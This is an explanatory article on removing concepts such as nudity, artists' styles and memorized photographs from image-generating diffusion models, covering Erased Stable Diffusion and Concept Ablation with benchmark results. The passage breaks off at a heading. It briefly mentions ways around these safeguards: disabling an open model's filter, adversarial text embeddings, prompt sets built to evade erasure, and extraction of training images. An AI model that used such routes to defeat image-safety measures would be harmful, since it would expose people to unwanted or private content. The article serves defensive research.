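# Removing concepts from image-generating diffusion models by fine-tuning or LoRA adapters, and why memorized training images resist it

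## How text-to-image diffusion models work, and what can be removed from them

A text-to-image diffusion model is a neural network that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. It starts with random noise and removes it over many small steps, guided by the prompt at each one. Stable Diffusion, an openly released family of such models, learned from LAION-5B, a web collection of about five billion captioned images, too many to vet by hand. After training, the models could draw naked bodies, imitate particular living painters and occasionally reproduce individual photographs almost exactly.

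Concept removal, or concept erasure, means editing a trained model so that it stops drawing a particular concept. A concept is anything that a prompt can name and many different images can show, such as a style or a cartoon character. Most methods use fine-tuning, which trains some or all of the model's weights further. Others leave the weights frozen and attach a LoRA adapter, a pair of small trainable matrices whose product is added to one of the model's weight matrices. Most experiments have used Stable Diffusion versions 1.4 to 2.0, which date from 2022.

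### Learning to predict noise

Training a diffusion model starts with spoiling pictures. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, mixed random noise into each training image over 1,000 steps, a very little at first and more towards the end. The arithmetic allows a jump straight to any step $t$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

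Here $x_0$ is the clean image, $\epsilon$ is the random noise, and $x_t$ is the noisy image at step $t$. The number $\bar\alpha_t$ sets how much of the original image remains. It falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 at the last step, where less than one per cent of the image's amplitude is left.

The network receives $x_t$ and the step number and estimates $\epsilon$. This estimate is the noise prediction, and nearly every removal method works by changing it. Subtracting the noise from a noisy image recovers the original, so a network that predicts noise well must have learned what images look like. Ho and colleagues also found that a plain squared error on the noise gave better pictures than the more principled statistical objective from which they had derived it.

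Generation runs the process backwards. The sampler starts from pure noise, uses the network to predict the noise, subtracts a scaled portion of that prediction, adds a little fresh noise and repeats. The 2020 system called the network 1,000 times for each picture. Later samplers need far fewer calls, and Stable Diffusion's developers tested their model with 50.

### Why the work happens in a compressed space

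Doing all this on raw pixels takes a lot of computation. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) reported that training the strongest pixel-based models of the time took the equivalent of 150 to 1,000 days on a single V100 graphics processor. Much of that computation goes into detail that no viewer would notice. They instead first trained an encoder, which compresses an image into a smaller grid of numbers called a latent, and a decoder, which turns a latent back into an image. The diffusion model then learns to denoise latents, and the decoder runs once at the end of generation.

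Stable Diffusion's encoder shrinks each side of the image by a factor of eight and keeps four numbers per grid cell. A 512-by-512 colour image, which has 786,432 numbers, becomes a latent of 16,384 numbers, 48 times smaller. The latent is denoised by a U-Net, a network that processes its input at several resolutions and combines the results. Most of this literature deals with removal methods that edit the U-Net and leave the encoder and decoder unchanged.

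### How a prompt steers the picture

A text encoder first turns the prompt into a text embedding, which has one vector (a list of numbers) for each word or word fragment. According to CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, version 1 of Stable Diffusion uses the text half of CLIP, a pair of networks that learned to match images with their captions. Version 2 uses a larger open counterpart. The U-Net receives the embedding rather than the words. It accepts any embedding of the right shape, including one that no typed prompt could produce, and such embeddings can be used to bypass many removal methods.

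The embedding enters the U-Net through its cross-attention layers. Each computes

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The queries $Q$ come from the partly denoised image, one for each location. The keys $K$ and values $V$ come from the text embedding, one of each for every token (a word or part of a word). The layer scores each query against every key and divides the scores by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors, to keep them from growing too large. The softmax turns each location's scores into weights that add up to one, and the location receives the average of the values under those weights. A location that matches "cat" therefore receives mostly the value for "cat". Trainable matrices produce $Q$, $K$ and $V$, and retraining the ones for $K$ and $V$ changes what a given word contributes to the image.

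The cross-attention layers don't necessarily hold everything the model has learned about cats. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska et al., 2023) compared two similar pictures of cars made from different prompts. Cross-attention helped to form the car when the prompt contained the word "car". The self-attention layers, through which parts of the image influence one another, contributed car features with or without the word.

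With the prompt included, the training loss for the whole system is

$$L=\mathbb{E}_{z,\,c,\,\epsilon,\,t}\Big[\big\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)\big\rVert_2^2\Big]$$

- $z$ is the latent of a training image, and $z_t$ is that latent with noise mixed in up to step $t$.
- $c$ is the text embedding of the image's caption.
- $t$ is the step, which the training program picks at random each time.
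- $\epsilon$ is the noise that actually went in.
- $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's noise prediction, and $\theta$ stands for all its weights.
- $\lVert\cdot\rVert_2^2$ is the squared error, summed over every number in the latent.
- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over images, captions, noise samples and steps.

A model trained this way follows prompts rather loosely. The usual cure comes from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training they blanked out the condition at random, so that one network learned to predict noise both with a description and without one. (For the later version 1 models, Stable Diffusion's developers dropped a tenth of the captions.) At each step of generation the sampler then runs the network twice and exaggerates the difference:

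$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)+\alpha\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)\big]$$

The term $\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)$ is the prediction with an empty prompt, and $\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)$ is the prediction with the prompt $c$. The guidance scale $\alpha$ controls how strongly the prompt steers the result, and $\tilde\epsilon$ is the prediction the sampler uses. At $\alpha=1$, $\tilde\epsilon$ equals the prompted prediction. Larger values, commonly about 7.5, produce images that fit the prompt better but vary less. Ho and Salimans write the same rule with a weight $w$, where $\alpha=1+w$.

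The bracket isolates what the prompt adds to the noise prediction. For a prompt such as "Van Gogh", it points towards images the model associates with Van Gogh. Gandikota and colleagues' Erased Stable Diffusion trains the model to move in the opposite direction.

### Why people want things removed, and why retraining seldom helps

Nudity was the first complaint developers tried to address. The first release of Stable Diffusion came with a filter that blocked explicit images, but the code and weights were public, so users could switch the filter off. Any safeguard outside the weights of an open model has this weakness, which explains much of the interest in changing the weights themselves.

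Artists object to models imitating their styles. A prompt such as "art in the style of" followed by a working painter's name can produce a passable imitation, and several artists sued the makers of Stable Diffusion in January 2023. Gandikota and colleagues asked 13 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how sure they were that a picture came from a given artist. Genuine works averaged 3.85, the model's imitations 3.21, and real works by a similar artist 3.16. These raters found the imitations about as convincing as the similar artist's work, though there were too few raters to distinguish between the last two scores. Owners of copyrighted characters have a related complaint, because users can put a character into any number of new scenes by naming it in a prompt.

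Private photographs raise a different concern, because the model can reproduce a picture that already exists. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023) describes an attack that extracted more than a hundred near-copies of training images from Stable Diffusion and Imagen, Google's text-to-image model. Some were photographs of identifiable people, and the prompt "Ann Graham Lotz" alone reproduced one of them. *Data Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (Alberti, Hasanaliyev and colleagues, 2025) gives two more reasons for removing data: privacy laws with a "right to be forgotten", such as the European Union's GDPR, and the discovery of child sexual abuse material in the LAION data.

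The obvious way to remove unwanted content is to take the offending images out of the training data and train again. Stability AI did roughly this with Stable Diffusion 2.0, which its developers trained from scratch on data filtered for explicit material. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card* lists 200,000 hours of training on A100 processors, or about a month on the 256 processors it names. Gandikota and colleagues give 150,000 GPU-hours, but that is the figure on the model card for version 1.

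The result was disappointing for a month of computing. On 4,703 prompts chosen to provoke inappropriate pictures, an automatic detector counted 796 images with exposed body parts from version 1.4 and 417 from version 2.0. The detector makes mistakes, so the exact counts aren't very reliable, but the drop was only about half. Users also complained that the filtered model produced worse images in general. Each new request, from the next artist or the next person in a photograph, would require another training run.

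### Two requests that are easy to confuse

A request to remove something from a model can concern either a single training image or something the model learned from many images. A woman who finds the model generating her own photograph is asking about one file. An artist may instead want to remove a style, which the model learned from an unknown number of images, many of which nobody could list.

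Gandikota and colleagues made this distinction in 2023. They called the unlearning of specific training data "very different" from their own problem of erasing a high-level concept learned from "a large and unknown subset" of the data. Alberti and colleagues address the first problem, data-point unlearning. In their definition, someone holds a training set $X$ and a known subset $A$ to remove, and the ideal outcome is a model that behaves as if it had trained on $X$ without $A$. A model retrained without $A$ is therefore the definite right answer, even if retraining takes a lot of compute. Removing "Van Gogh's style" has no such reference model, because nobody can say which images to leave out.

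The two requests also differ in what the model should still be able to generate. Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Dori*, give the example of a copyrighted photograph of a car. Its owner wants the model to stop reproducing that photograph but doesn't object to other pictures of cars. A concept-removal method aimed at "car" would stop the model from drawing any car. Alberti and colleagues go further and allow the model to produce even a removed image if a model trained only on the remaining data could have produced it.

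A famous painting has features of both a concept and a memorized image. It is a single work, but the web has many photographs of it, and users can name it in a prompt as easily as they can name a style.

Training images that a model reproduces are called memorized images. Kowalczuk and colleagues distinguish verbatim cases, where the output matches a training image almost pixel for pixel, from template cases, where only a part such as the background recurs. A trigger is any prompt or text embedding that causes the copying. Tests of memorization rely on old models even more than tests of concept removal do, because Stable Diffusion 1.4 is the only version with a large public list of prompts known to produce memorized images, and because newer models train on data with fewer duplicates, which reduces copying.

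### How researchers measure success

For object classes, the simplest test is classifier accuracy, the share of generated images in which a separate image-recognition network finds the object named in the prompt. After a successful removal, accuracy should fall for the target and stay steady for everything else. Scores need to be compared with those of the unedited model, which may already be low. Unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 scores only 15.6% on "cassette player", so a low score after an edit may have little to do with the edit.

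The CLIP score measures how well a picture fits its prompt, as the similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the image and the text. *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) introduced it to grade captions and multiplied the similarity by 2.5 to spread out the results. Not every later paper does this, so raw numbers from different papers may not be comparable. The score is also crude. In one table from Gandikota and colleagues, real photographs score 0.1561 against their captions, slightly below the 0.1592 for Stable Diffusion's pictures.

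FID, the Fréchet inception distance, compares whole collections of images. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) defines it by running real and generated images through a recognition network and comparing the average and the spread of the features that come out:

$$\text{FID}=\lVert m-m_w\rVert_2^2+\text{Tr}\big(C+C_w-2(CC_w)^{1/2}\big)$$

Here $m$ and $C$ are the mean and covariance of the features of the generated images, $m_w$ and $C_w$ are those of the real ones, and $\text{Tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower FID is better. Because FID is computed over thousands of images at once, a model can completely lose the ability to draw one character or imitate one painter while its FID barely changes.

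The SSCD score is used to check whether a model has reproduced a memorized image. It measures the similarity between two images' descriptions, which are produced by a copy-detection network from *A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection* (Pizzi, Dutta Roy and colleagues, 2022). That paper defines two images as copies only if both derive from the same original picture, so two photographs of the same car don't count. Kowalczuk and colleagues treat any score above 0.7 as a copy, and they define the memorization rate as the share of memorized images that the model reproduces at least once in ten attempts. By that measure, unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4 reproduced 98% of its verbatim-memorized images from their original captions. Other studies use different thresholds, and the score is unreliable for template cases, where only part of the picture is copied.

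## Erased Stable Diffusion: training a model away from a concept it knows

Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) removes a concept from a model given only the concept's name. Gandikota and colleagues introduced it in 2023, and researchers were still using it as a baseline in 2026. During image generation, classifier-free guidance adds a multiple of the difference between the model's noise predictions with and without a prompt. ESD instead trains the model to subtract that difference, so the change is stored in the weights and is part of every downloaded copy of the model.

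### Deriving the training target

The derivation starts from how likely each image ought to be after the edit. Let $\theta^*$ stand for the original weights, $\theta$ for the edited ones and $c$ for the target concept. The goal is

$$P_\theta(x)\propto\frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c\mid x)^{\eta}}$$

Here $P_{\theta^*}(x)$ is the probability that the original model draws the image $x$ without a prompt, and $P_{\theta^*}(c\mid x)$ is the probability that $c$ describes that image. The exponent $\eta$ sets the strength of the removal. Suppose the original model is equally likely to draw two pictures, and the probability that "Van Gogh" describes them is 0.9 for the first and 0.001 for the second. With $\eta=1$, the edited model should draw the second picture 900 times as often as the first. With $\eta=2$, the ratio is 810,000, so the first picture becomes very rare, though the formula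 never makes it impossible.

A diffusion model has no component that computes $P(c\mid x)$. Bayes' rule replaces it with quantities the model does represent:

$$P(c\mid x)=\frac{P(x\mid c)\,P(c)}{P(x)}$$

Taking the logarithm of the first formula turns the division into a subtraction. Taking the gradient with respect to the image then gets rid of $P(c)$, which doesn't depend on the image, and leaves

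$$\nabla\log P_\theta(x)=\nabla\log P_{\theta^*}(x)-\eta\big[\nabla\log P_{\theta^*}(x\mid c)-\nabla\log P_{\theta^*}(x)\big]$$

Each gradient is a direction in which to change the image's numbers so that the image becomes more probable. A noise prediction points the opposite way, because subtracting noise from a picture makes it look more like a real one. Tweedie's formula, a result from statistics, makes the relation exact: at step $t$ the gradient equals the noise prediction multiplied by $-1/\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$. Every term has the same factor, so it cancels. For a noisy latent $z_t$, the result is the training target:

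$$\epsilon_{\text{target}}=\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t)-\eta\,\big[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,c,t)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t)\big]$$

This is the formula for classifier-free guidance with $-\eta$ in place of the guidance scale $\alpha$.

The argument is only approximate at the intermediate steps, because the first formula describes finished images, and dividing one distribution by another and then adding noise doesn't give the same result as adding the noise first. Classifier-free guidance relies on the same approximation and works well in practice. The formula also describes what the model should generate with no prompt, whereas ESD trains the model to produce the target when the prompt is $c$. How much this training affects other prompts depends a good deal on which layers are trained.

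Gandikota and colleagues checked that the bracketed term isolates the concept. They took it from the tenth of 50 generation steps, amplified it tenfold and ran it through the decoder to get a visible picture. The picture showed recognizable patterns of the style or object named in the prompt.

### One training step

Training uses two copies of the model. One is frozen and keeps the original weights $\theta^*$ throughout. The other starts out identical and gets edited. Each step goes as follows:

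1. The edited model starts from random noise and generates an image for the prompt $c$, but stops partway, at step $t$. This gives a partly denoised latent $z_t$.
2. The frozen model predicts the noise in $z_t$ twice, once with the prompt $c$ and once with an empty prompt.
3. The training program combines the two predictions into $\epsilon_{\text{target}}$.
4. The edited model predicts the noise in the same latent with the prompt $c$, and the program adjusts its weights to reduce the squared difference from the target.

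The method doesn't require collected images of the concept, because the model generates its own training examples. The edited model produces the latents, so later training steps focus on whatever it still draws when prompted with the concept's name. The frozen copy provides a fixed reference for what the concept looked like before the edit.

The standard settings are 1,000 updates with the Adam optimizer, a batch size of one and a learning rate of $10^{-5}$. In *EMMA*, Wei, Nakashima and Garcia (2025) measured 12 to 14 minutes of training per concept on one workstation graphics card. Much of that time goes into step 1, because every update needs a new run of the sampler. Grebe, Braun and colleagues (2026) also point out this inefficiency in *GEM*.

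A single number from the latent shows how large the effect is. Suppose the original model predicts 0.20 for it with an empty prompt and 0.50 with the prompt "Van Gogh". The difference is 0.30, so with $\eta=1$ the target is $0.20-0.30=-0.10$. That is a modest change, but guidance magnifies it when someone generates a picture. At a guidance scale of 7.5, the original model's final prediction was

$$0.20+7.5\times(0.50-0.20)=2.45$$

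and the edited model's is

$$0.20+7.5\times(-0.10-0.20)=-2.05$$

The two results are equally far from 0.20, on opposite sides, so typing "Van Gogh" now steers the image away from Van Gogh about as strongly as it used to steer the image towards him.

The second calculation assumes that the prediction for the empty prompt is still 0.20 after training. The loss doesn't guarantee this, because it covers only one prompt, the name of the target, and has no term for the empty prompt or anything else the model can draw. ESD relies on a short training run with a low learning rate to leave the rest of the model roughly as it was.

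### Which layers to train

Gandikota and colleagues describe two versions of the method, which differ only in the weights they train. ESD-x trains the cross-attention layers, where the text embedding enters the U-Net. ESD-u trains all the other layers, which the paper calls unconditional because they don't receive the text embedding directly. A number at the end of the name gives the strength, so ESD-u-3 is ESD-u with $\eta=3$.

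Gandikota and colleagues based this choice on a comparison of two car pictures, in which only the contribution of cross-attention depended on the word "car". Editing cross-attention mostly changes how the model responds to particular words. When they used ESD-x on "Van Gogh", the style disappeared if the prompt contained his name, and other artists' styles stayed much the same. ESD-u also removed elements of Van Gogh from many other styles. ESD-x suits artists' styles because some artists may want theirs removed while others want theirs kept, as Gandikota and colleagues note on their project page.

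Erasing nudity calls for the broad version, ESD-u, because Stable Diffusion often draws naked people when the prompt doesn't mention nudity. ESD-x, whose edit is tied to the word "nudity", works less well on such prompts. Automatic classifiers tested both versions at the same strength on the sexual category of Inappropriate Image Prompts (I2P), a public set of prompts that tend to produce offensive pictures without explicitly asking for them. They flagged 35% of the unedited model's images, 23% after ESD-x-3 and 12% after ESD-u-3.

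A later test with more direct prompts produced the same order. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Human Feedback Inversion*, generated 5,000 images from prompts that combined the word "body" with the names of 50 countries. A detector classed 74.2% of the images as unsafe for the unedited model, 14.3% after ESD-x-3 and 4.4% after ESD-u-3.

### Removing an artist's style

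The 2023 study of styles used ESD-x on four contemporary artists (Kelly McKernan, Thomas Kinkade, Tyler Edlin and Kilian Eng) and one series, *Ajin: Demi-Human*. Users had reported that Stable Diffusion could imitate all five. The 13 participants gave about 170 ratings each, scoring each image from 1 to 5 after seeing it beside five genuine works.

ESD's competitors were two methods that leave the weights alone and intervene during generation. A negative prompt puts the artist's name where the guidance formula normally has the empty prompt, so that guidance pushes away from the artist. Safe Latent Diffusion subtracts an extra term for the unwanted concept at each step. The average ratings, with 95% margins of error, were:

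| Model | Images in the removed style | Images in the style of an artist not removed |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited Stable Diffusion | 3.21 (±0.15) | not applicable |
| ESD-x | 1.12 (±0.06) | 2.92 (±0.18) |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 2.00 (±0.14) | 2.50 (±0.16) |
| Negative prompt | 2.22 (±0.16) | 2.44 (±0.15) |

A rating of 1.12 is almost the lowest possible and far below the 3.16 that participants gave to real works by a similar artist, so the edited model's pictures resembled the artist much less than another painter's did. The right-hand column covers models edited to remove a different artist, such as pictures in Kinkade's style from a model edited to remove Edlin's. ESD-x did better there than both competitors. Its 2.92 is still somewhat lower than the unedited model's 3.21, though the margins of error overlap slightly.

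LPIPS, a score for how different two images look, suggests more spillover than those ratings do. Gandikota and colleagues used it to compare pictures from before and after the edit for ten artists. Pictures in the removed style changed by 0.31 to 0.47, and pictures in other styles changed by 0.15 to 0.26. The untargeted pictures changed roughly half as much as the targeted ones, even if participants still mostly recognized the artist.

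A low similarity rating doesn't show what the model drew instead, or whether it was still a painting. To test this, Kim and colleagues generated 1,000 images for each of three better-known painters, asking for "a painting of" an object in the artist's style. They used a CLIP classifier to check whether each image was recognizable as the artist's work and whether it looked like a photograph. After ESD-x, the classifier still recognized Vincent van Gogh in 45.0% of the images, Edward Hopper in 64.4% and Leonid Afremov in 13.5%, compared with over 95% for all three with the unedited model. The share of images classified as photographs rose from 2.9% to 15.9% for Van Gogh and from 0.6% to 25.4% for Afremov.

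This removal is much weaker than the one the 13 participants saw. Some of the gap may be due to using a classifier as the judge, since it can detect traces that people miss. Van Gogh and Hopper are also far more famous than Edlin or Eng, and the training data probably contains many more copies of their work. The near-perfect rating from 2023 doesn't apply to every artist.

### Removing nudity

Gandikota and colleagues trained ESD-u-1 on the single word "nudity" and ran it on all 4,703 I2P prompts. A detector found exposed body parts in 796 of the original model's images and 134 of the edited model's, a fall of 83%. It found them in 417 images from Stable Diffusion 2.0, which Stability AI had retrained on filtered data. At least on these prompts and by this detector, a few minutes of fine-tuning removed more nudity than a month of retraining.

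Removing nudity didn't seem to make ordinary pictures worse. FID improved from 14.50 to 13.68 on 30,000 captions of everyday photographs. Gandikota and colleagues suggest that this small improvement may occur because the photographs contain no nudity, so images from a model that no longer draws it resemble them slightly more. Raising $\eta$ removes more nudity but damages other pictures. Removing whole classes of object works less cleanly.

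At high enough settings, Safe Latent Diffusion removed more than ESD. In the sexual category of I2P, classifiers flagged 16% of images after ESD-u-1 and 6% with Safe Latent Diffusion at its maximum setting. However, anyone with the code can switch off Safe Latent Diffusion, which isn't possible with ESD.

Erasing "nudity" also slightly reduced other kinds of flagged content. The share of images flagged fell from 43% to 37% in the violence category and from 52% to 41% in the shocking content category. When the training prompt was instead a list of twenty terms, including "blood", "cruelty" and "weapons", those figures fell to 24% and 16%. ESD can evidently target a long, varied list of terms, which is useful when no single word covers what a developer wants to remove.

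The model may not need to be pushed *away* from the concept. With $\eta=0$, the bracket in the target disappears, and the edited model learns to treat the concept's name as an empty prompt. In the worked example, the target would be 0.20 instead of -0.10. Kim and colleagues use this target in their method, Safe self-Distillation Diffusion (SDD). On their "body" prompts, SDD left 2.8% of images unsafe, compared with 11.3% for ESD-u-1. This shows that a neutral target can be enough, but it doesn't isolate the effect of $\eta$, because SDD also trains different layers and replaces the frozen copy with one that slowly follows the edited model.

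### Does ESD remove a word or a meaning?

Because ESD-x edits the layers that process the prompt, it might only break the link between one phrase and one kind of picture. Gandikota and colleagues tested this by training ESD-x separately on five paraphrases that don't contain the words "Eiffel Tower", such as "Parisian Iron Lady" and "A famous landmark of Paris". They then generated 100 images with each model from prompts that named the tower, such as a request for people cycling towards the Eiffel Tower. The tower appeared in 79 of the unedited model's images and in an average of 38 after the edit.

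They concluded that the method responds to underlying meaning and doesn't overfit to specific words. The drop is too large for the wording alone to explain, so that seems partly right. But the tower still appeared in nearly half of the pictures that used to contain it, so the edit only partly transferred from one phrase to another. The test also covers only one, very distinctive landmark.

In the opposite case, which matters more in practice, a developer removes a concept by name and a user then describes it without naming it. Gandikota and colleagues report trying this too, "with similar results", but give no numbers.

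### ESD against later methods

Those numbers come from EMMA, a benchmark by Wei and colleagues that covers 206 concepts. It prompts each edited model with the concept's name, variations on the name, and descriptions that ChatGPT wrote to avoid the name. For "dog", one description mentions a loyal companion with a wagging tail. Classifiers check the resulting images for the concept. The benchmark also tests whether the model can still draw the concepts most similar to the target.

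The table gives ESD's results as percentages of images. The first number in each pair is for unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4, and the second is for the model after ESD.

| Type of target | Target absent when named | Target absent when described at length | Similar concepts still drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 5.7 → 89.7 | 23.2 → 61.7 | 94.5 → 74.6 |
| Celebrities | 10.3 → 96.8 | 92.5 → 97.9 | 82.2 → 68.6 |
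| Art styles | 32.2 → 98.3 | 89.1 → 95.5 | 68.7 → 20.0 |
| Unsafe content | 47.1 → 80.5 | 60.6 → 70.7 | 63.1 → 48.0 |
| Brand logos | 57.3 → 90.1 | 84.2 → 89.2 | 39.2 → 27.1 |

ESD still does well when the prompt names the target. Of the four methods that Wei and colleagues ran on Stable Diffusion 1.4, it came first for art styles and second for objects, unsafe content and logos. When the prompt describes the target instead of naming it, ESD struggles mainly with objects, which still appeared in 38.3% of images. Its high scores for described celebrities mean little, because the unedited model could hardly ever draw the right person from a description.

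The last column shows that ESD kept fewer similar concepts than the other three methods in every row. For art styles it kept 20.0%, while MACE, a 2024 method that uses LoRA adapters, kept 58.1%. Wei and colleagues think the likely reason is ESD's use of the empty prompt, since steering towards it can remove information that other concepts need. ESD's loss also has no term to protect other concepts, which probably makes the problem worse.

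These figures are hard to reconcile with the 2023 ratings, in which other artists' styles were almost unchanged. EMMA tests 40 styles instead of five artists and deliberately includes styles close to the erased one, but even for randomly chosen styles, the recognition rate fell from 67.5% to 31.3%. The larger test deserves more weight, although its classifier recognized the intended style in only about two thirds of the unedited model's images.

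*Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared seven methods, including ESD, on 33 targets such as celebrities and cartoon characters, with 16,000 prompts for each target. No method did best on all the criteria, which included removal, image quality, damage to related concepts and performance on prompts in other languages.

ESD was designed to remove one concept at a time, and it works poorly on long lists of people. In *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing in Text-to-Image*, Tian, Nan and colleagues (2025) used ESD-x to remove 50 celebrities at once. A face-recognition network then identified the removed celebrities in only 7.3% of images, but it identified 100 other celebrities in only 10.4%, down from about 89%, so the model had largely lost the ability to draw famous people. After MACE removed the same 50, the figure for the others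 was 84.6%. Removing styles did less damage. When Tian and colleagues removed 100 styles at once, the CLIP score for 100 other styles fell only from 29.02 to 28.90, though that score measures how well a picture fits its prompt more than whose style it is in.

Comparisons on nudity need care because some use ESD-x rather than ESD-u, the version meant for removing it. Tian and colleagues ran ESD-x on the I2P prompts and counted 315 detections of body parts, compared with 111 for MACE and a total of 743 across categories for the unedited model. ESD-x therefore reduced detections by 58%, whereas Gandikota and colleagues measured an 83% reduction for ESD-u. The two studies counted different body parts (Tian and colleagues included armpits and feet), but one would expect a smaller reduction from training the wrong layers.

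The most recent comparison, in Kil, Nam and colleagues' *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026), tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 on four sets of prompts that researchers had designed to get past safeguards. A vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures, judged the results. For the unedited model, between 25% and 64% of the images in each set were acceptable. That rose to between 65% and 86% after ESD (2023), and to between 72% and 91% after SDD, which some of the same researchers developed. Kil and colleagues' new method, which steers the image during generation and leaves the weights unchanged, reached 84% to 97%. On everyday prompts, however, ESD and SDD stayed closer to the original model's pictures, as measured by FID, than any of the other methods tested.

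All of these results come from U-Net models. Grebe and colleagues adapted ESD to FLUX.1 [dev], a more recent open model that uses a transformer instead of a U-Net. FLUX is a rectified flow model, which predicts a velocity (the direction in which to move from noise towards an image) rather than noise. The formula for the target stays the same, with velocities in place of noise predictions. The choice between ESD-x and ESD-u is harder to transfer, because FLUX processes text and image together in shared attention layers and has no separate cross-attention to train.

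On FLUX, ESD barely reduced nudity, lowering the share of unsafe images on the I2P nudity prompts from 20.2% to 17.6%. Grebe and colleagues' own method, GEM, lowered it to 6.8%. Even when prompts plainly asked for a naked person, 56 of 100 images were explicit after ESD, compared with 77 before it and 10 after GEM. Training took 32 minutes with ESD and three and a half with GEM.

By contrast, ESD almost completely removed named people and characters. Before ESD, a classifier recognized Albert Einstein and Angela Merkel in all 100 FLUX images of each. Afterward, it recognized Einstein in one and Merkel in none. But ESD again damaged related concepts. With Einstein removed, Nelson Mandela, Hillary Clinton and Barack Obama were recognizable in only 55% of their pictures on average, compared with 83% after GEM. In a smaller test on Stable Diffusion 3, ESD reduced the number of recognizable images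 of the cartoon character Stitch from 100 to 6, while three other characters were still recognizable in 83% of theirs.

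## Concept Ablation: choosing what the model draws instead

ESD trains a model to move away from a concept, but its loss doesn't specify what the model should draw instead. Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023) developed Concept Ablation at about the same time, in *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. With this method, the user chooses the replacement, called an anchor concept, which is either broader than the target or similar to it. The model then learns to draw the anchor whenever a prompt asks for the target. After the edit, a prompt for Grumpy Cat, a cat that became famous online for its scowl, should produce some other cat, and "Olive trees in the style of Van Gogh" should produce an ordinary painting of olive trees.

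By this definition, the edit succeeds if the target prompt produces images with the same distribution as the anchor's, and if closely related concepts, such as other cat breeds, look the same as before.

### From two distributions to two noise predictions

Let $c$ be a prompt that names the target, such as "a photo of a Grumpy Cat", and let $a$ be the same prompt with the anchor in its place, "a photo of a cat". As before, $\theta^*$ stands for the original weights and $\theta$ for the edited ones. The objective is

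$$\min_\theta\; D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_{\theta^*}(z_0,\dots,z_T\mid a)\;\big\Vert\;P_\theta(z_0,\dots,z_T\mid c)\big)$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how poorly the second distribution fits samples from the first. It is zero only when the two are identical. Here it compares whole generation runs, from pure noise $z_T$ to the finished latent $z_0$.

Nobody can compute this directly, but it simplifies in three steps:

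1. The probability of a run is the product of the probabilities of its denoising steps. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the starting noise cancels because both models draw it from the same distribution. What remains is one KL divergence per step.
2. Each denoising step draws from a normal distribution whose variance is fixed in advance. Between two normal distributions with the same variance $\sigma^2$, the KL divergence is $\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2/2\sigma^2$, so only the means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ matter.
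3. Each mean is a weighted combination of the current latent $z_t$ and the noise prediction. Both models start from the same $z_t$, so that part cancels too.

The result is a squared difference between two noise predictions, with a weight $w_t$ for each step:

$$L=\mathbb{E}\Big[w_t\,\big\lVert\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,a,t)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)\big\rVert_2^2\Big]$$

In the single-number example from the previous section, the original model predicted 0.20 with an empty prompt and 0.50 with "Van Gogh", and ESD's target was -0.10. If the model predicts 0.35 with the anchor prompt "painting", Concept Ablation's target is 0.35. At a guidance scale of 7.5, the final prediction is $0.20+7.5\times(0.35-0.20)=1.325$, the same as the original model would compute for "painting". ESD with $\eta=0$ has the same target as Concept Ablation with an empty prompt as the anchor.

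### Turning Grumpy Cat into a cat

Kumari and colleagues prepared the training data for Grumpy Cat without collecting any photographs. ChatGPT wrote 200 prompts containing the word "cat", and the original model generated 1,000 images from them. They gave each image a second caption by replacing "cat" with "Grumpy Cat" in its prompt. At each training step, the program adds noise to one of these images, has the model predict the noise with each caption, and moves the "Grumpy Cat" prediction towards the "cat" prediction. A hundred steps were enough, and the method takes about five minutes per concept on two workstation graphics cards. Training on 200 images worked almost as well as training on 1,000, and using 10,000 brought no further improvement.

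This procedure takes two shortcuts. The exact objective uses latents from the original model's generation runs, but the program adds noise to finished images, which is much faster. To save memory, the program also gets the "cat" prediction from the network it is editing instead of a frozen copy of the original, and blocks that prediction from changing the weights. This only works if the network's predictions for "cat" stay roughly the same during training.

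Changing what the model draws for "Grumpy Cat" can also change what it draws for "cat", because the longer phrase contains the shorter one. To help prevent this, Kumari and colleagues added a regularization loss, which is the ordinary diffusion training loss on the 1,000 images with their original "cat" captions.

The method also has a second version. The model-based version, described so far, matches the model's own prediction for the anchor. The noise-based version pairs the caption "Grumpy Cat" with a picture of some other cat and trains the model in the usual way, to predict the random noise added to the picture. The model-based version learned faster and preserved related concepts as well or better. The noise-based version did poorly on Nemo, the cartoon fish, and R2D2, the *Star Wars* robot. The model's prediction is probably a steadier target because the added noise is different every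 time, but the experiments don't test that explanation.

### Why not just maximize the loss?

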